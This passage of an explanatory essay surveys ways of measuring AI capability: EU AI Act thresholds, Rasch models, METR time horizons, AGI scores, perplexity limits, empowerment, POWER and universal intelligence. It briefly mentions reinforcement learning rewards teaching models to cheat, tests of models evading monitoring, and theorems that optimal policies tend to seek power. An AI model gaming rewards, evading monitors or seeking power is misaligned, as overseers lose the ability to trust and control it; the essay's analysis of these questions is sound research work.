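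We could instead compare one capability at a time and count any model that equals the record in at least one, but that would include many specialized models. To sort models as the law seems to intend, we need to rank any model against the leaders by overall capability, which means deciding how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest such an ordering. They wrote the proposal as outside experts for the Commission's research centre, and it isn't the Commission's position. Their example combines four tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval):

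$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,L + 1.98\,H - 5.25$$

The letters stand for the four results in that order, each between 0 and 1. The weights come from applying principal component analysis to the results of more than 30 models. This statistical method finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example of a reference model.

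With these weights, a model that scores 10 percentage points lower than GPT-4o on programming can make up for it by scoring about 6 points higher on the science questions. The Act doesn't settle whether that is a fair exchange. The choice of weights matters less if models that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, and Hobbhahn and colleagues cite evidence that they are. But then dominance would already rank most pairs of models, and the weights matter most for the pairs it leaves unranked.

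The proposal also sets minimum results so that weak models don't need the full set of tests. For example, a model below 65% in general knowledge falls outside the definition. A model with 60% on that test and perfect results on the other three would be excluded, even though its score of 3.86 would be far above GPT-4o's. The percentages are only illustrative, but any such minimum is a partial return to dominance, since it stops strength in one area from making up for weakness in another.

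To make the comparison fair, Hobbhahn and colleagues compare models under identical conditions. Every model answers without worked examples, reasons step by step, and uses the same setting for randomness. The researchers argue that a regulator needs only relative differences, not each model's best performance. Fixing the conditions also prevents a company from choosing ones that lower its model's score so that it can avoid the extra duties. For the same reason, the proposal lets the regulator's result override the company's if the regulator gets a substantially better one by the same method.

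Because the definition compares models with the most advanced current ones, a model can stop qualifying as having high-impact capabilities even if it hasn't changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months, and accept that some models would then no longer qualify.

The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. Any two models can be compared by the computation used to train them, but a model trained efficiently on good data can fall below the threshold and still outperform one above it.

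## Measuring capability by the difficulty of tasks

A high jumper's result is the height of the highest bar she clears, not the percentage of bars she clears, which she could raise just by asking for lower ones. We can measure other capabilities in the same way, by ordering tasks from easy to hard and finding the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time. Franchak and Adolph found this level for each person as a doorway width. We can tell which of two doorways is harder to get through by measuring them, but with sums or computer programs, someone first has to decide what makes one task harder than another.

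### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simple model for this in 1960, originally for school tests. It places an agent's ability $\theta$ and an item's difficulty $b$ on the same scale, where an item is a single question or task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If the ability $\theta$ equals the difficulty $b$, the agent succeeds half the time. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are $e^{\theta-b}$, so one more point of ability multiplies them by about 2.7.

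Suppose agent A has an ability of 2 and agent B an ability of 1, and both try three items:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 88% | 73% | 27% | 63% |
| Agent B | 73% | 50% | 12% | 45% |

A leads by 15 percentage points on the first item, 23 on the second and 15 on the third. But A's odds are 2.7 times B's on all three. This lets us compare the agents without knowing how hard any item is. Take only the items that exactly one of them solves:

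$$\frac{P(\text{A succeeds, B fails})}{P(\text{B succeeds, A fails})} = \frac{e^{\theta_A-b}}{e^{\theta_B-b}} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

The difficulty cancels out. If the agents succeed or fail independently, A will be the one that succeeds on about 73% of these items, whether the test was easy or hard.

The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. It also doesn't show how many *times* more capable one agent is than another. If we write $A = e^{\theta}$ and $B = e^{b}$, the model becomes $P = A/(A+B)$, which makes the same predictions, but the agents' abilities are now 7.4 and 2.7 instead of 2 and 1. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly argues that benchmark scores can put models in order but can't show how much better one is than another, and so can't settle whether progress is speeding up.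 The Rasch scale is slightly more informative, because a gap of one point always means the same ratio of odds.

### When success curves cross

In the Rasch model, every agent's success falls off equally steeply as the items get harder. Suppose we give each agent its own slope $a$ and replace $\theta - b$ with $a(\theta-b)$. Agent C has an ability of 1 and a slope of 3, and agent D has an ability of 2 and a slope of 0.5:

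| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 95% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Agent D | 73% | 62% | 38% |

The success curves of C and D cross at a difficulty of 0.8. C is better on all easier tasks and D on all harder ones, so neither dominates the other. If capability is the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time, D is more capable, because its level is 2 and C's is 1. If we require success 80% of the time, C can handle difficulties up to 0.54 and D only up to −0.77. C is probably the better choice for filing tax returns, and D for looking for proofs that someone will check.

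A single scale can also fail because the tasks need different skills. The walking robot can recover a flight recorder more easily on land than at sea, while the submarine can do so more easily at sea, so no single difficulty rating for each task would suit both machines.

The Rasch model is therefore a claim about particular agents and tasks, and it can be false. Where it is true, the gap in ability between two agents doesn't depend on which of those tasks the testers pick. The abilities are still relative to that family of tasks, and can't be used to infer how the agents would perform on other families.

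### Abilities instead of average scores

An average score depends on which tasks the testers pick. If they replace the hardest of the three items with another of difficulty 0, agent B's average rises to 65%. That is higher than A's 63% on the original test, even though A is better at every item.

José Hernández-Orallo has long argued that AI researchers should measure abilities and not just performance on tasks. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, meaning properties that we infer from measurements, as we infer a fever from a thermometer reading. Measuring an agent's ability helps us predict how it will perform on a particular item. From B's ability of 1, we can calculate that it has a 12% chance of success on an item of difficulty 3. Its average score of 45% is a poor guide to that chance.

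Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that when we talk about abilities, we no longer have a clear definition of the tasks involved, whereas anyone can check whether an agent performed a stated task. He looks to psychology for a list of abilities, particularly the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities correspond roughly to subfields of AI. However, psychologists derived this hierarchy from how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in machines.

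### Rating what a task demands

Evaluators usually estimate an item's difficulty from which agents fail it, so the estimate depends on which agents they tested. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the item itself. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. *Scales++* (2025), which uses these scales to pick smaller sets of test items, lists 16 of the demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and modelling other minds. A language model, GPT-4o, uses a rubric to rate each item from 0 to 5.

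A question about which colleague an email is most likely to offend might be rated 4 for modelling other minds, 2 for identifying relevant information and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 63 tasks from existing benchmarks this way and tested 15 language models on them. The ratings alone can reveal a badly designed benchmark. For example, if every item in a reasoning test requires specialist chemistry, a low score may only mean that the model doesn't know chemistry.

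A model's success rate falls as the demand on a scale rises, and Zhou and colleagues measure its ability on that scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model solves 72% of items rated 3 for quantitative reasoning and 41% of those rated 4. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at about 3.7, which is roughly the model's ability. Repeating this for every scale gives an ability profile. The estimate for quantitative reasoning should leave out items that demand more on another scale, because a model may fail those for reasons other than the arithmetic.

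Zhou and colleagues also train a program, called an assessor, to predict whether a model will succeed on an item it hasn't tried. The assessor uses the item's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. It predicted success better than fine-tuned language models and better than predictors that used numerical summaries of an item's text. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence for the scales, because average scores from old benchmarks help least in those cases.

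Of all the scales here, these come closest to measuring a property of the agent. An item rated 4 remains a 4 when better models arrive. A model's level depends on the rubrics and on how GPT-4o applies them, but not on which other models were tested. A new task could also require something that none of the 18 scales covers.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing, regardless of how long the AI takes.

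Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as it stood with a later set of 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. People and AIs get the same instructions, and the same program scores their answers. Typically about four software engineers try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that 20 minutes and 80 minutes give 40. For 29% of the tasks METR couldn't get valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead. Each AI then tries the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its success rate $p$ on tasks with human time $t$:

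$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, the time at which $p$ is one half. In METR's original version, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both vary between AIs, so the curves can cross. If all AIs share the same $\beta$, this is the Rasch model with $\alpha$ as the ability and $\beta\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian compared how well the two versions predicted results held back from the fitting. The version with a shared $\beta$ did better on 11 of the 12 measures, so the Rasch assumption seems reasonable, at least on these tasks.

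GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, one of the leading models when they wrote, at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the results carried over to real work. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is about a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings, which would take just under four years at one doubling every seven months.

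METR kept adding new models to its chart until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos. In its next update, that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One general problem is that when an AI solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the difficulty at which its success rate would drop to half. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

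### What a time horizon leaves out

A 50% horizon doesn't tell us how long a task can be if we need the AI to be reliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points to the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. He proposes that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so that its success rate halves with every additional horizon's length:

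$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $h$ is 110 minutes, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes and a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. With the same $h$ and a slope $\beta$ of, say, 0.6, METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. The difference is larger for long tasks. On an eight-hour task, Ord's formula gives a 5% chance of success and METR's curve, with that slope, gives 22%.

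Equal ratios of human time also needn't be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to 26 AIs. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between some older models. It matters less for AIs with longer horizons, because the curve is close to a straight line beyond half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

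Another objection is that METR's longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in more than length. *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that a short task may be a web search, while a long one may need expert knowledge of machine learning. The horizon then measures a mixture of stamina, knowledge and coding skill. A defender can reply that real long tasks usually need more knowledge too, and that human time only has to *predict* difficulty. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it doesn't justify the common reading that an AI with a two-hour horizon can concentrate for two hours.

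The time a task takes people doesn't predict its difficulty for AIs equally well for all tasks. Ord notes that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AIs, and that AIs can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time. Still, Ord thinks such a clear trend across different tasks suggests that the horizon measures something real.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than METR's trend predicts. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. Naam blames benchmarks that include only tasks a machine can score, and credits METR with working on the problem. Both sets of figures could be right, because an AI's horizon can differ between tidy, self-contained tasks and messy ones.

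A time horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks and the people who were timed, as well as on the AI. If METR had recruited engineers who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled, but the doubling time would have stayed the same. Timing people is also expensive. For new benchmarks, *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from AIs' results and converts it into human time. This is cheaper, but the conversion has to hold for kinds of work on which nobody has been timed.

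### Ten abilities in one score

Another way to measure general capability is to compare an AI with a person, one ability at a time. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. They test an AI on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth 10% of its AGI Score. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

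They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, describes the resulting profile as jagged, with high marks for knowledge and serious gaps elsewhere, including in storing long-term memories. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The paper praises the definition for drawing on a century of psychological testing and for specifying exactly whom an AI has to match. It also finds the definition unclear about whether performing well when prompted is enough.

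The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers a whole family of averages instead:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for one ability. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ penalise weak abilities more heavily, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Suppose one agent scores 80% on nine abilities and 10% on memory, and another scores 60% on everything:

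| | Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | Geometric mean ($p \to 0$) | Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven agent | 73% | 65% | 47% |
| Even agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The uneven agent scores higher on the first two averages and lower on the third. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues for a heavy penalty because an extreme deficiency in any one ability usually impairs a person's general functioning. This seems less certain for machines. A program that can't form long-term memories may manage quite well if it can write notes to a file, though we then have to decide whether the file is part of the agent.

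The choice of average doesn't affect what counts as reaching AGI, because an agent gets 100% on any of these averages if and only if it scores 100% on all ten abilities. It affects only how close an AI seems to be. A score of 73% therefore depends on the tests, the human standard and the rule for combining the results, as well as on the agent. The ten separate scores don't depend on that rule, and anyone choosing an AI for a particular job would learn more from them.

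### Perplexity as one yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that involves no tasks in the ordinary sense. Most training of a language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Its loss is the average surprise of the correct token, measured on text that it didn't train on:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

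Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ given the earlier tokens. Perplexity is $e^L$. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

That was roughly the loss of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking results when OpenAI began using it on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He tracks loss mainly because a benchmark can only test for capabilities that someone has already thought of. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

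OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They didn't say in their post where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories kept to it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

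To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index, which Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed, combines many benchmarks in much the same way as the Rasch model combines items. As Epoch AI's *introducing the epoch capabilities index eci* explains, models count as more capable if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as harder if capable models can't score highly on them. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

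| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi, draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's chart, which shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

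Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. He thinks later training mostly elicits capabilities that the model gained in pretraining. If he is right, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had about the same latent capability, and their developers elicited more of it each time. Loss would then measure latent capability, which is worth limiting because anyone with the pretrained model could elicit the rest later. But no one could tell from GPT-4o's loss how much there was to elicit. And if reinforcement learning can also *create* capabilities, a limit on loss would not cover those at all.

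Kaplan also fears that a limit would change what laboratories do, since a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A laboratory could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

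Even as a measure of pretraining, loss is hard to interpret, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A smaller drop in loss could therefore be a bigger advance. For example, if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third.

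A pretrained model's loss also depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens. If a model's total surprise over a passage is 800, its loss is 0.80 when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.89 when it is split into 900 longer ones, even though the model predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but laboratories also test on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected for this reason that their scores aren't directly comparable. A common limit would need a common test text that no laboratory had trained on. Someone would have to keep that text secret and run the tests, perhaps the outside auditors whom Kaplan wants to place inside the laboratories.

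## Measuring what an agent can do when no task is named

A time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose, and perplexity depends on the text they used. Three formal measures avoid that choice by using either no task or a vast range of them. Empowerment measures how many different results an agent could bring about, whether or not anyone wants them. POWER averages over many possible goals. Universal intelligence adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate.

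### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to show that we value options before we know what we'll need them for. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, had proposed a way to measure options in 2005. They treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor reading as the message received. The mutual information $I$ between the two is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about the actions. Empowerment is the highest value this can take, whatever way the agent chooses its actions:

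$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\ S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1}$ are $n$ consecutive actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after them, and $p(a)$ is the probability of each sequence of actions. If the sequence of actions fully determines the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and its sensor shows which cell it is in. In the open, one move can leave it in any of five cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so its empowerment is only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. With two moves, the agent can reach 13 cells from the open (3.70 bits) but only six from the corner (2.58 bits).

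Noise lowers these figures. If the agent in the open ends up in the intended cell 80% of the time and in each of the other four 5% of the time, its empowerment falls to 1.2 bits, less than in the corner without noise. If it lands in a random cell whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. For a robot arm that can stop at any point along a rail, noise also keeps empowerment finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat and sensor noise limit how finely a physical agent can distinguish results.

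Results that the agent can't perceive don't count. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a certain neuron fire, but for Klyubin and colleagues this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any effect of it. If the grid agent's sensor showed only whether it had moved, its empowerment in the open would be 1 bit. Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's body, including its sensors, and on its situation, but not on its policy, because the maximum covers every way of acting, much as Goodwin's capability covers every controller. An agent that never moves has the same empowerment as one in the same cell that moves constantly.

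Whether an agent's knowledge affects its empowerment depends on which version of empowerment is used. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives formulas for two versions, one that lets the choice of actions depend on the state of the world and one that doesn't. Suppose the robot at the safe can perceive only whether the door is open. For a safe that opens on 7, dialling 7 opens it and any other digit doesn't, so under the first version the robot has 1 bit of empowerment. The second version first averages over the ten equally likely digits. The door then opens one time in ten whatever the robot dials, so its empowerment is zero. For this robot, knowing the digit is therefore worth 1 bit.

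An agent can also be wrong about its own empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from how the world really works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. A robot that is sure the safe opens on 3 has 1 bit of subjective empowerment even if the dial is disconnected.

More recent definitions of empowerment take the agent's policy into account again. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes a 2025 definition by Abel and colleagues that takes the maximum only over a given class of agents. If the class contains only programs that fit on a small computer, the computer's limits can lower the result. Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with *plasticity*, which measures the reverse influence, that of an agent's observations on its actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates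 empowerment from written records of language-model agents' actions and observations. Such an estimate probably reflects the agents' habits as well as their options, since the records contain only actions that they took.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) objects that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of $n$. Suppose a robot has to alternate between a corridor and either of two rooms. Starting from the corridor, it has 1 bit of empowerment if $n$ is odd, because it could be in either room after $n$ steps, and none if $n$ is even, because it must be back in the corridor. Measuring empowerment over the whole series of sensor readings would fix this, but Turner and colleagues prefer to start from goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their formal measure as POWER.

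A goal $R$ assigns a reward to each state. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For a distribution of goals $D$:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction rescales the total so that an agent receiving the same reward at every later step gets a score equal to that reward.

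Suppose a robot at a junction must enter one of $k$ rooms and then stay there for ever. Each room's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one room, the robot's POWER is the average reward, 1/2. With more rooms it can pick the best. The chance that all $k$ rewards are below $x$ is $x^k$, so the best one is on average:

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

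With three rooms, POWER is therefore 3/4. With 100 rooms it rises only to 0.99, because the best of a few rooms is usually good already. Empowerment keeps growing, from 0 bits for one room to 1.58 for three and 6.64 for 100.

The result depends on the distribution of goals. Suppose one door leads only to room A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. If only A carries a reward, the door to A gives more POWER. But if we move the reward to each room in turn, the door to B and C gives more POWER in two cases out of three. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If state X offers a copy of every option that matters at state Y, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give X more POWER than Y as give it less.

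This does not cover states whose options are too different to match up. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves more broadly that no notion of power that would be useful for a wide range of goals can rank every pair of options. A single distribution over goals does rank every pair, but only by fixing how much each goal counts, as the weights in a combined test score do. POWER also does not mean power over other people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that seeking POWER is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

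### What POWER assumes about knowledge

POWER, like empowerment, measures an agent's body and situation, because the formula uses the best possible policy rather than the agent's own. That policy also uses every fact about how the world works. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results. For example, an agent can have the power to win the lottery because some policy picks the winning ticket.

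They therefore define a second version, which replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of buttons to press. In the left-hand state, half the buttons lead to one end state and half to another. In the right-hand state, one button leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. With uniform random rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent's POWER is:

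| What the agent knows | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare buttons | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Learning about two buttons reverses which state gives the agent more POWER. The original definition gives only the bottom row. An agent would be very unlikely to find those two buttons by trial and error.

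The safe example works the same way. If the robot must dial a digit, the safe ends up either open or shut. The original definition gives the robot a POWER of 2/3, as if it could choose between the two. If the robot doesn't know the right digit, each digit has the same one in ten chance of opening the safe, so the robot's POWER is 1/2, the same as if it had no choice.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure how well an agent does across all environments that a computer could simulate. Each environment $\mu$ sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. Its universal intelligence is:

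$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

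A very basic learner scores higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It usually takes the action with the best record, but tries a random one 10% of the time. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to Deep Blue's score. A learner that remembers two steps does better still, because it can detect patterns that the basic learner can't, such as a reward given only when the agent's action differs from its previous one.

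This measure depends only on the agent's policy. Legg and Hutter represent the agent as a rule that turns its history into its next action, so its body is effectively part of each environment, and its current location makes no difference. Knowledge, whether present from the start or learned quickly, matters only if it leads to reward. Luck in a single environment counts for little. In one example, a questioner points to a series of \$10 notes and hands over each one if you answer "yes", but shoots you if you say "yes" to the 13th. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" to the 13th and survive. Saying "yes" still scores better overall, because simpler environments, where "yes" keeps earning money, have more weight.

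*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer descriptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting. That seems fair, because a rule about which explanations to believe doesn't show that success in simple environments matters more.

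No program can calculate the score, because none can calculate $K$ for every environment. The score's main use is as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to describe a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the maximum score but could not run on any computer. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes the score calculable by replacing the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, but someone must once again choose the tasks.

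The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by saying that a rat with human-level learning ability wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead limits the agent's computation. It measures descriptions on one fixed machine and counts computation on another, so that improving the agent's hardware doesn't change how complex the problems are.

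### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another reference machine changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a translator for the other's programs. But a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

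This can change how agents rank. Suppose one robot always dials 7, another always dials 3, and they are otherwise alike. If a safe that opens on 7 takes 20 bits to describe on one machine and a safe that opens on 3 takes 25, the first robot scores higher. On a machine with those lengths swapped, the second robot scores higher.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score from nearly one end of the scale to the other. In the paper's example, the agent's first action decides whether it gets the maximum reward for ever or nothing for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. AIXI gets the highest score under the reference machine it was designed with, but it scores close to zero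 under one that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where its first action leads to no reward.

Any policy that a computer can run, even doing nothing, can also score as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter show this by giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but never rewards it again once it deviates. For agents with a fixed, finite lifetime, they construct a machine on which all policies score the same.

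Policies also can't be ranked by dominance, where one policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another, because for any two policies there is always an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. The ranking therefore depends entirely on how the environments are weighted.

A bad reference machine does much less harm to a program that only predicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a bad choice of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when the program predicts a computable sequence. A predictor learns the right answer after each mistake, whereas an agent that expects disaster from an untried action may never try it, and so never learn that it was safe.

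Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's proofs don't refute this because they use contrived machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. Requiring short translators between machines doesn't obviously help, because in one version of the construction, programs for an ordinary machine need only about 10 extra bits on the biased one. We would also need to choose a machine on which to measure the translators' length.

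### Many options or great skill

Suppose one robot can reach any of 100 rooms but picks one at random. Another can reach only two, but always picks the better one for its goal and is just as skilful in other environments. With uniform random rewards, the measures give:

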